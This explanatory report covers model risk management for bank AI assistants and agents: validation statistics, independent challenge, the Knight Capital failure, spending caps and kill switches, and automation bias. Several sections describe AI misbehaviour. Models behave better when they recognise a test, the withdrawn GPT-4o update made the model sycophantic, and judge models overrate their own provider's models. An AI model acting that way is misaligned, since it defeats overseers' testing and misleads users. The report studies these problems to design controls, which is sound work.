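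When failures are rare, the judge is better for filtering replies than for measuring the failure rate. If 10 replies in 10,000 are bad, a judge with the same accuracy would flag about 309, of which 9 are really bad. Employees can read the flagged replies in about two days and find those 9, but they will miss the tenth. If they find no bad replies among those flagged, the upper bound on the failure rate after n tests is 3/(0.9 × n), because the judge catches only 90% of bad replies. For 3,000 tests, that gives a bound of 0.11% instead of 0.1%.

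Who should grade the replies, and how far they should stand from the people who built the assistant, is part of effective challenge.

### Deciding whether to release the assistant

The bank should fix the pass mark before the test, for the same reason that it defines failures beforehand. One guide to where to set it is how well people do the same job. Breeden, in *Model Risk Management for Large Language Models in Financial Services*, points out that the same judge model can grade both the assistant and call-centre staff, which makes their error rates directly comparable. But if the judge tends to give higher scores to text that resembles its own writing, the assistant will look better than it should in the comparison, so people should regrade a sample from both groups.

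Another guide is cost. Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest multiplying the share of each kind of reply by its cost and adding up the results. If 0.4% of replies give a wrong fee, at an average cost of $30, and 0.05% give a wrong deadline, at an average of $400, the expected loss per conversation is

0.004 × $30 + 0.0005 × $400 = $0.12 + $0.20 = $0.32,

or $320,000 a month. The wrong deadlines are eight times rarer but cost more in total, so the bank should probably fix them first.

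A bank might require the upper bound on the rate of severe failures to be below 0.5%. In a test of 3,000 independent conversations, the assistant passes if it has no more than eight severe failures. An assistant with a true rate of 0.4% meets the bank's standard but would fail the test about five times in six, because 3,000 conversations are too few to distinguish 0.4% from 0.5% reliably. The bank can pay for a larger test, which makes most sense for a top-tier system, or accept that it will sometimes delay an assistant that meets its standard.

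"Validated" then has a fairly precise meaning. The bank can state that a particular version of the assistant, with its March prompts and documents, had four severe failures in 3,000 conversations drawn from last year's records, and that the 95% upper bound on the severe failure rate was 0.3%. Unlike with a one-word entry in the inventory, a manager can use that statement to decide whether to release the assistant and can see when it no longer applies.

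### Test questions the model has already seen

Language models can overfit too, and on a much larger scale than credit models. Providers train them on text from the internet, which includes many published tests and their answers. A model may then do well on a test because it has learned the answers, and it will do worse on new questions of the same difficulty.

Researchers can check whether test questions have leaked into a model's training data by writing new questions that match the old test. In 2024 a group at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, did this for a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Some models scored several percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models did about as well on both. Leaks therefore don't make every published score worthless, but a bank usually can't tell which scores are inflated, because providers disclose so little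 about their training data.

A bank that tests with its own customers' questions avoids most of this, but some of those questions may closely match the "frequently asked questions" page on its website, which is probably in the training data, perhaps with last year's fees. The bank should also check that its contract prohibits the provider from training on its prompts, since these would include the test questions.

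Test questions are most likely to leak within the bank. Developers run the test, see that the assistant gets 30 questions wrong, and change the prompts until it gets them right. This is good development, but those questions have then shaped the design and can no longer validate it independently. Suppose developers have seen 1,000 of the 3,000 test questions and fixed every failure among them, while the assistant fails on 0.9% of new ones. The test would show about 18 failures in 3,000 questions, a rate of 0.6%.

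A bank that tests an assistant repeatedly can get a pass by luck, even if it uses new questions each time. An assistant whose true failure rate is exactly 0.5% has about a 4% chance of passing the eight-failure test. If the team makes ten changes that have no effect and runs a new test after each, the chance of passing at least once is about 32%. Validators should therefore keep a set of questions that developers never see, use it rarely, and record every attempt, including failed ones.

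### Models that recognise a test

A credit-scoring model gives a real applicant and an invented one with the same data the same score, because none of its inputs show whether the applicant is real. A language model receives the whole text of a conversation, which may contain signs of a test, such as a customer named John Doe, an account with exactly $1,000 in it, or a request that neatly sets one rule against another.

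Some models pick up such signs and behave differently. Breeden cites a 2024 paper by Aadesh Salecha and colleagues, who gave personality questionnaires to several language models. The models gave more socially desirable answers once they had seen enough questions to infer what they were taking. AI companies have since reported that some of their newer models write, in their reasoning before answering, that a situation looks like a test. In some safety experiments, the models behaved better when they appeared to recognise a test.

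This weakens the claim that the assistant has been "validated", and a larger sample can't fix the problem. The 3/n calculation assumes that test conversations and real ones have the same failure rate. If the assistant is more careful during tests, 300,000 clean results would give a very precise estimate of its failure rate in tests, which would be lower than its rate in real use.

A model probably answers ordinary questions about fees, such as overdraft charges, much the same way in a test as in real use. The difference matters more for hostile questions, which often look staged. An assistant that refuses to reveal another customer's balance to an obvious tester may still reveal it to someone who sounds like a worried relative.

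The bank can make the signs of a test harder to find by using real customers' wording, realistic account data and whole conversations, and by scattering the hostile requests among ordinary ones. To check whether the assistant behaves differently when it recognises a test, testers could give it the same 1,000 requests twice, once in a tidy form that looks like an examination and once in the style of real customers. If it fails 5 times on the tidy version and 20 times on the realistic one, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. That wouldn't prove that the model had recognised a test, because the messy wording may simply be harder to understand. Either way, the bank should use the higher failure rate and compare it with the rate among real customers as soon as that is available.

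## Challenge by people who did not build the model

The developers of a customer-service assistant usually know it better than anyone else in the bank. They also want to release it, so banks rely on effective challenge from reviewers who did not build it and have expertise, independence and standing.

### What a challenger does

Suppose developers propose a new credit score for personal loans and claim that it works for the self-employed. The reviewer first asks for evidence, such as the number of self-employed borrowers in the data and the number of those who defaulted. This takes expertise, because a reviewer who doesn't know that self-employed people's incomes can change sharply from year to year may not think to ask.

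The reviewer may then build a rival model, which can be much simpler than the original, using perhaps only five facts about each borrower. Suppose the two models agree about most past loans, but the original puts 600 self-employed borrowers in its safest group, with a predicted default rate of 2%, while the rival rates them as risky. If the bank's records show that 42 of the 600 defaulted, or 7%, the reviewer has found a group whose risk the original underestimated, even if the rival is the worse model overall.

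The reviewer records the problem as a finding, with a severity, a deadline and the name of the person who must fix it. The reviewer can then refuse approval or impose a condition, such as using the score only for salaried applicants until the developers fix the problem. Someone has to check that the bank meets the condition, and nobody did this for the VaR model in the London Whale affair.

A reviewer who lacks independence, perhaps because their bonus is tied to loan volumes, has a reason to overlook the 42 defaults. A reviewer who lacks standing may report the defaults, but the bank may still launch the score unchanged.

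### Does the reviewer need a separate department?

In 2011, US supervisors strongly emphasized validators' independence. They even suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their work and to "the degree of critical, unbiased review", as Sullivan & Cromwell note. The 2026 guidance is much briefer. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies still want reviewers to be independent enough to stay objective, and they mention conflicts of interest between the reporting lines of developers and validators. But they wrote that the quality of validation depends on "the rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure".

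There is a good case for this change. A separate department can still do poor work, and a small bank with four people who understand credit models may be unable to split them between two departments. The regulator had already promised community banks that it would not criticise them solely for how often or how broadly they validated their models, if their choice was reasonable (OCC, 2025). According to the software company MathWorks (2026), a former senior regulator argued in Risk.net that the agencies were mainly correcting their own examiners, some of whom had treated the old guidance as hard requirements. ProSight reports the view that banks can also justify using outside or shared validators, provided these have the expertise and authority to challenge developers.

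A separate reporting line is easier for an outsider to verify than the rigour of a review. An auditor can check in minutes whether the validator reports to the head of lending, but would need days to judge whether the validator asked the right questions. A separate reporting line is also most useful when a rigorous review finds a problem that is expensive to fix. KPMG expects the end of mandatory annual reviews to let model risk teams operate as an "agile business partner". That may speed up their work, but a reviewer who shares the project's deadlines will find it harder to refuse approval. For a top-tier model, a bank would be wise to keep the separate reporting line even though its supervisor no longer emphasises it.

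### When banks gain from low estimates

Capital rules can be used to study whether a bank's self-interest affects its models. Banks must fund part of their business with shareholders' money, called capital, which they generally find more expensive than borrowing. Regulators let many large banks calculate the required amount with their own models, so a lower estimate of risk saves the bank money.

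*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) studied value at risk (VaR) at large American, European and Canadian banks from 2002 to 2013. Losses should exceed a 99% VaR on about 0.63 days per quarter, however risky or well capitalised the bank is. The average across 497 quarterly observations was 0.54, close to the expected rate. But when a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded VaR 1.17 more times in the following quarter. This estimate controls for lasting differences between banks and for shocks common to all of them.

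Begley and colleagues used a threshold in the rules to test whether the weaker banks simply had worse models during the 2008 crisis. A bank with up to four exceedances in the past year is in the "green" zone, while a fifth brings closer scrutiny and a higher capital requirement. A bank that has just crossed the threshold already faces much of this penalty, so it has less to lose from understating its risk again. Banks just over the threshold had almost five times as many exceedances in the next quarter as banks just under it. Their models may have been slightly worse, but that could hardly explain such a large difference.

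Several banks often share one large loan, and each estimates the borrower's chance of default. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared these estimates and found that banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loan. In their draft, *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), low- and high-capital banks' estimates of default probability differed by as much as one percentage point. The draft put the possible effect on a typical loan's risk-weighted assets (the measure of risk that determines required capital) at 33%, but slides on the research give a maximum of 20%. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than its direction.

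The pattern persisted after Plosser and Santos allowed for each bank's lasting characteristics, including its attitude to risk, so it probably doesn't just reflect greater optimism at banks with little capital. Those banks' estimates were also worse at explaining the interest rates on their loans, which suggests that the estimates left out some of what the banks knew.

Germany allowed an even closer comparison because, from 2007, its large banks moved their loans to model-based capital rules one portfolio at a time. Two banks lending to the same company could therefore both estimate its chance of default when only one bank's estimate affected that bank's capital requirement. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found that estimates for the same company in the same year were 22–29% lower where they determined capital (for example, 0.71–0.78% instead of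 1%). Using actual default rates instead of the estimates would have raised the capital required for all loans under the model-based rules by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

The banks charged similar or higher interest on these loans, so they probably knew the loans were not safer. But Behn and colleagues found no significant drop in the estimates when an existing loan moved to the new rules. The understatement was worst for new loans. It could have happened without anyone deliberately lowering a number, because incentives can also influence the many small choices that go into a model.

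Supervisors had approved the German models, so formal approval alone did not prevent the bias. But none of the three studies observed validators at work, so they can't show how much of the bias better reviewers would have removed.

### The European Central Bank's review

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, began a review of their capital models in 2016. Its inspectors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. According to the ECB's *FAQ on the Targeted Review of Internal Models*, 161 of the investigations covered credit risk, 31 covered market risk, and 8 covered the risk that the other party to a trade fails to pay.

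The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports more than 5,800 findings, or about 29 per investigation, and rates about 30% of them as severe. For loans to households and small firms, 67% of investigations produced at least one severe finding about estimates of default. The share was 95% where inspectors examined estimates of how much the bank loses after a default.

The ECB let banks keep using their models, but restricted some models or required more cautious estimates. It expected these limits, together with the model changes it approved, to raise risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% of the total covered by the models it investigated. At the basic international minimum of 8%, banks would need about €22 billion more capital. The estimate excludes the repairs the ECB ordered, because their effect depends on how each bank carries them out.

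The inspectors also found weaknesses in how banks challenged their own models. In a separate review of governance at 55 banks, 14 of the 45 formal findings concerned internal validation, more than any other topic. Some banks' validators were not properly independent, and many banks lacked suitable tests or thresholds for judging a model's performance.

These figures need some caution. The ECB acknowledges that some findings reflected unclear rules or past differences between countries. A higher risk estimate is also not necessarily more accurate, particularly when a supervisor has added a safety margin. And the ECB could withdraw permission to use a model, which gives its inspectors far more authority than most internal reviewers have. The review is good evidence that skilled outsiders with authority find many problems, but neither it nor the three academic studies compared model failures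 at banks with strong and weak internal challenge.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model too eager to please, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

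The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before launch, the company ran its usual tests of mathematics, coding, chat and safety. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The test results generally looked good, and users seemed to like the new version.

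OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model, in sessions it called "vibe checks". Some of them said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, though the company had been discussing the risk for some time, and none of the launch tests measured it. The metrics were good and the users who had tried the update responded well, so OpenAI launched it despite a few testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

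The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving, so OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the problem. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The testers had relevant expertise, but their doubts had little influence compared with the numbers. The numbers were also less independent than they seemed. Thumbs-up ratings helped to train the model and were among the measures in the A/B test, so training the model to win users' approval was likely to improve its test results.

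The testers' doubts about this update proved right, but OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. A company that stopped for every vague doubt would release very little. A short delay to devise a test for the doubt would often be a better response.

Suppose a bank's reviewer thinks a new version of the assistant agrees with customers too readily. The reviewer could ask it 400 neutrally worded questions about dispute deadlines, then repeat them with the customer insisting on a wrong date. If the assistant gives a wrong deadline 4 times in the first round and 36 times in the second, the project team can't dismiss the concern as a matter of taste.

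OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy. It also promised to block launches when indirect measurements or testers' judgements indicate behaviour problems, even if A/B tests look good. A bank could adopt a similar rule that a reviewer's written concern delays a release until someone has tested it.

### Can one language model challenge another?

A judge model is much cheaper than human reviewers, but its value as a challenger depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the assistant's model. Researchers have measured these shared errors in several ways.

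*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

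Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied judge models that had to pick the better of two replies. They used the average correlation between the judges' errors to estimate how many independent judges a group is equivalent to, with the adjustment that statisticians use for repeated test questions. Ten judges built from small open-weight models had a correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three providers, were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

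To see what this means for a bank, suppose two models each judge 10,000 replies as good or bad, and each is wrong 8% of the time. The chance that both are wrong about the same reply is

0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 4.8%,

compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent.

| Outcome for 10,000 replies | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| The models disagree | 1,472 | 648 |
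| They agree and are right | 8,464 | 8,876 |
| They agree and are wrong | 64 | 476 |
| Share of agreements that are wrong | 0.75% | 5.1% |

Shared errors make the result look more reassuring, because the models disagree less often. A bank that has people read only the disagreements would correct 324 of the first model's 800 errors and miss the other 476.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which model was right.

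Using a different kind of model may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised models built to make judgements. The language models repeated nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors. Some of these may be disagreements among the human graders who supplied the correct answers. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of faulty answer keys by randomly reversing up to 10% of the human labels. This barely changed the correlation they had measured, though systematic human mistakes could matter more.

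*C2-Faith* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. Three judge models looked for faults that researchers had inserted into step-by-step reasoning. The judges missed mostly different faults, so together they might have caught more than 98%. But one also flagged 29.6% of the unaltered reasoning, so a bank that investigated every flag would waste a lot of time. Inserted faults may also be easier to spot than the plausible mistakes that language models make themselves.

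Hossain and colleagues found that strong and weak models shared fewer errors with each other than with models of similar strength. Combining six leading models with five small ones was equivalent to having 3.8 independent judges. But a majority vote of these eleven was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the three leading models from different providers, at 93.3%. On a second set of questions, about safety, the eleven scored 71.3% and the three scored 68%. A bank would have to test each combination on replies that people had already graded.

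A second model can still be a useful challenger if people read the replies on which the models disagree and a random sample of those on which they agree. In the example with correlated errors, a sample of 300 would contain about 15 wrong judgements, enough to reveal the problem.

### Finding people who can do it

The ECB found that some internal audit departments lacked staff with the necessary skills even for credit models, which banks have used for decades. People who understand language models are probably harder to find, and the team building the assistant wants to hire them too. A bank with only two such people may assign both to development and leave the review to someone who can't question their work.

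A bank can get round this by dividing the job. An experienced call-centre employee can write difficult questions about disputed payments and recognise wrong answers, while a statistician from the credit team can decide how many replies to check. Neither needs to know how a language model works. The bank then needs specialists mainly for hostile testing and for tracing the causes of failures, and it can hire an outside firm for both.

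Outside testers have no stake in the project and may have seen the same attack succeed at other companies. But they also want to win the next contract, as rating agencies did before 2008. The bank's risk department should therefore hire them and receive their report, rather than leaving this to the team that wants to release the assistant. Under the 2026 guidance, sound practice includes overseeing outside reviewers and making their work part of the bank's wider model risk management.

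The provider has the most technical knowledge and can examine the model's internals, but it is judging its own product and doesn't know the bank's prompts or documents. Its tests may also serve a different purpose from the one a bank assumes. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly covered harm by malicious users. It had used hallucination tests more to track progress than to block releases, though a bank would probably care most about hallucination. OpenAI has since promised to treat hallucination as a possible reason to block a launch.

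For an assistant that answers customers directly, the best arrangement is probably an internal reviewer who can delay the release, outside testers who try to attack the assistant, and the provider's test results as a guide to what needs more testing. A small bank may have to buy nearly all the expertise, but it should still name an employee outside the project who receives the testers' report and has the authority to refuse approval, because a contractor can't give itself that authority.

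## Setting permissions and human approval

After reviewers finish assessing a model, someone with the authority to refuse it decides whether the bank may use it, and for what. For a credit score, this mostly means deciding who may rely on the number, but for an agent it means deciding which actions the software may take without human approval. Banks have much less practice setting permissions for agents, and the nearest precedent in finance is automated trading.

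### Approving a model for a stated use

An approval normally covers one use and comes with conditions. A credit committee might approve a new score only for personal loans of up to $20,000 to salaried applicants. It might also require a loan officer to review anyone who scores within 20 points of the cut-off, and have the approval expire after a year unless someone renews it. Good conditions are based on what the validators found. If the development data contained few large loans, the $20,000 limit keeps the bank from using the score on loans where it has little evidence.

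The conditions work because a score doesn't issue a loan by itself. Either a loan officer reads it or the lending software applies a fixed rule, such as approving salaried applicants with scores above 680 for loans under $20,000. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, point out that time, review and the chance to reverse a decision typically separate a wrong estimate from a loss. An agent removes most of that gap because, for example, it sends a $40 refund as soon as it decides that a customer should get one.

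In a 2024 speech reported in ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024), Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, compared banks' adoption of AI to the history of electronic trading. In both, the technology first informs people's decisions, then helps them act, and finally acts by itself. Hsu wanted banks to put clear controls between these stages, and a failure at one trading firm shows what can happen without them.

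### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a New Jersey brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router failed on 1 August 2012, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, reconstructed the failure in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

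Knight had written new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that day. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router, so Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was filled. Knight didn't retest Power Peg after the move.

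From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

At about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system at Knight began emailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, seven servers handled orders correctly. On the eighth, 212 customer orders set off Power Peg, which kept sending new orders long after it had filled the original ones.

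In 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had never meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back. Those positions cost it more than $460 million. The loss nearly bankrupted Knight, and the SEC fined it $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

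Senior staff had noticed at the opening that a large position was building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the software didn't stop new orders once the position passed it. The monitoring screen showed trades only after they had happened. It didn't display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technology staff tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

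### Limits that work before the trade

Since 2011, an SEC rule has required brokers to have controls that can block an order before it reaches the market. The controls must stop orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also stop orders that are clearly mistaken, because the price or size is unreasonable or because they duplicate earlier orders. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

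Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it met the rule. But the review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It didn't cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to set live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved but didn't check whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

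The SEC noted that Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. With 212 orders going in and millions coming out, this check would have revealed the fault quickly, even if nobody at Knight remembered that Power Peg existed. An automatic stop linked to the $2 million limit would also have worked without anyone knowing the cause. Simple limits on quantities are therefore especially useful for agents, whose faults are hard to predict.

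### Choosing an agent's permissions

A bank's refund agent needs similar limits. The table gives one possible set, together with the problems that each setting would leave.

| Choice | Possible setting | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data it reads | Fees and payments of the customer who has logged in | It misreads them |
| Actions it takes | Returning a fee to the account that paid it | It refunds a fee that the customer really owed |
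| Spending caps | $50 per refund and $30,000 a day | It pays many small refunds wrongly before reaching the cap |
| Reversibility | Refunds become final after 24 hours | Nobody notices the mistake in time |
| A way to stop it | A switch that blocks payments and sends requests to staff | It makes payments before anyone uses the switch |
| Human role | Staff approve unusual refunds and monitor the rest | A wrong refund looks normal |

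The limits belong in the payment software rather than in the prompt. Narrow permissions also reduce what an attacker can gain. According to Morrison Foerster, under the OCC's examiner framework a bank may treat the breadth of an agent's permissions as part of its "attack surface", the set of openings an attacker could use.

The kill switch should block the payment function but leave the language model running, so that the assistant can still answer questions about fees. Staff will use the switch more readily if it doesn't shut down the whole service. The bank should test it regularly and name the people who may use it at any hour. Tolomia (2026) reported in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* that US examiners already ask about kill switches in routine examinations.

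### What a daily cap saves

Suppose the agent receives 2,000 refund requests a day, each for $40, and normally grants 30% of them. It pays 600 refunds a day, or $24,000. Then a fault makes it grant every request. The $50 cap on each refund doesn't block any of these payments, because each is for $40.

| | No daily cap | Daily cap of $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid each day | $80,000 | $30,000 |
| Extra cost each day | $56,000 | $6,000 |
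| Extra cost after three days | $168,000 | $18,000 |
| Wrong refunds each day | 1,400 | 525 |
| Entitled customers left waiting each day | 0 | 375 |

With the cap, the agent stops after 750 refunds. If requests arrive evenly around the clock, it reaches that number at 9 a.m. on the first day, and the breach raises an alarm. The extra cost reaches $18,000 only if nobody responds to the alarm for three days.

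The $18,000 is too favourable, though, because some of the apparent saving is money the bank owes. Each day the bank pays 750 customers, 525 of whom have no right to a refund, and another 375 who are entitled to one come too late to be paid. Once the bank has paid those 375, the extra cost is $21,000 a day, or $63,000 after three days, which is still much less than $168,000.

A lower cap would catch the fault sooner but would also stop the agent on busy days. At the usual 30%, the $30,000 cap allows for 2,500 requests, a quarter more than normal. A mistaken fee charged to thousands of accounts could easily produce more than that, and the agent would stop when many customers needed refunds.

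A second limit could avoid much of this trade-off. For example, the software could pause the agent whenever the agent had granted more than half of its last 100 requests. An agent that granted every request would stop after at most 51, by which point it would have wrongly paid about 36 refunds, or roughly $1,400. A busy day alone wouldn't trigger this limit. The bank would still need the daily cap, because the second limit would miss a fault that raised the approval rate from 30% to 45%.

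### Approval or supervision

According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's examiner framework distinguishes two roles for people. A human in the loop reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. A human on the loop actively monitors the system while it acts by itself, and has the "authority and practical ability to intervene". A bank may choose between these roles based on the volume of work and much the same factors it uses to rank the system.

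"Practical ability" is an important qualification. Knight had senior people watching its positions, but they lacked an alarm, a clear view of where the trades were coming from and a procedure for disconnecting the router. A supervisor of the refund agent would need all three.

Requiring approval before each refund looks safer but takes a lot of work. If checking one refund takes three minutes, checking 600 a day takes 30 hours, or about four employees' time. When the fault makes the agent propose 2,000 refunds in a day, most of them wrong, the same four people have less than a minute to check each one.

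### How well do people catch AI errors?

The quality of human approval depends on the reviewer's attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Recent experiments have found this bias in tasks that resemble approving an agent's work.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who viewed it favourably. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. Some participants had to correct any figure they marked as wrong, and this extra work made them more likely to accept wrong figures. A bank that lets staff approve a refund with one click but makes them write a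 paragraph to refuse one is therefore likely to get too many approvals.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked with a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily noticed mistakes that caused a visible failure. They often missed the others and remained highly confident, partly because they ran generic checks that couldn't reveal the problem. Most wrong refunds would cause no visible failure either. A reviewer who confirms that the amount is under $50 and the account exists has not checked whether the customer was entitled to the money.

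Better displays may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with twelve participants. In the first, participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions. The final result was still wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to calculate the savings from an annual aquarium pass. One participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the food order, although the browser showed only two.

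The researchers then designed an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. The study had only twelve participants, so it may have been too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy.

Other evidence is more encouraging. In an identification task described in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's advice, and switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. Answering first may have helped, and a bank could ask its reviewers to make their own decision before seeing the agent's for a sample of refunds. But reviewers who distrust the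 agent too much will refuse refunds that customers should get.

Expertise also seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks from their own field, while five of the nine used paid online workers who knew little about the task and had little stake in the result. Experienced call-centre staff may therefore do better than Beck and colleagues' participants, who were also online workers. However, none of these experiments had people approve hundreds of similar payments a day for months, and boredom could cancel the advantage.

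### Using reviewers where they help most

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity have identified "approval fatigue", in which users get used to confirmation requests and stop examining them, as a core weakness. Microsoft has argued that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people. An attacker could exploit approval fatigue by flooding reviewers with harmless requests before a harmful one.

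A bank can safely refer fewer cases to people only if it can identify the ones that need review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one system needed people to review 39.2% of its work, while the other needed 29.6%. At 2,000 requests a day, that is 784 reviews compared with 592. A bank choosing between two agents should therefore compare how much review each one needs as well as how often it is right.

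The refund agent might need staff approval only for second refunds in the same month and refunds on recently opened accounts, perhaps 60 a day instead of 600. Staff should see the transactions behind each request, not just the agent's conclusion, because the message "$40 refund approved" looks the same whether or not the agent checked the account. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone doesn't reliably catch agents' errors, so people need to supervise the work while it is under way.

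The bank can also test how often its reviewers catch wrong refunds. Over a month, it could mix 40 wrong refunds with real ones and set the software to block payment if a reviewer approves one of the 40. If reviewers catch 28, their catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 82%. At 70%, they would miss 420 of the 1,400 wrong refunds on the day of the fault, which would cost $16,800. That estimate is probably too low, because reviewers would have far less time than usual for each refund.

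These results are a good reason not to rely on human approval alone. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, have also questioned the human in the loop as a control and suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more. For routine refunds, it is probably best for software to enforce the caps, people to approve a few unusual cases, and a supervisor with a working off switch to watch the rest.

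### A loss formula borrowed from credit risk

Even with these controls, some wrong refunds will get through. Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the money lost after a default, and the amount owed at default. A $10,000 loan with a 2% chance of default and a 60% loss after default has an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.6 × $10,000 = $120.

Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, propose a similar formula for a single agent:

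expected harm ≈ probability of harmful action × severity × blast radius.

The blast radius is how much the agent's action can reach, such as the money or customer records within its permissions. The probability depends on the number of steps the agent takes, T, and the chance that any one step is harmful, h:

probability of harmful action = 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ.

Severity depends on the size of the harm and on recoverability, which is the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected:

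severity = magnitude × (1 − recoverability).

Suppose the refund agent takes ten steps per request, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm. The probability of a harmful action is then about 1% per request. A harmful action can cost the bank up to the $50 cap, and the magnitude is 1 because the whole payment is at risk. If the bank detects half of these errors in time and recovers the money in 40% of those cases, recoverability is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which reduces the severity to 0.8. The expected harm is 0.01 × 0.8 × $50 = $0.40 per request, or $800 a day.

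The formula is useful for comparing controls. If a 24-hour hold on payments let the bank recover every refund it knew to be wrong, recoverability would rise to 0.5 and the expected harm would fall to $500 a day. Cutting the agent's steps from ten to five would reduce the expected harm to about $400 a day. Nagaraj and Lee write that doubling the number of steps more than doubles the risk when h is small, but under their formula the risk slightly less than doubles, from 0.996% to 1.981%.

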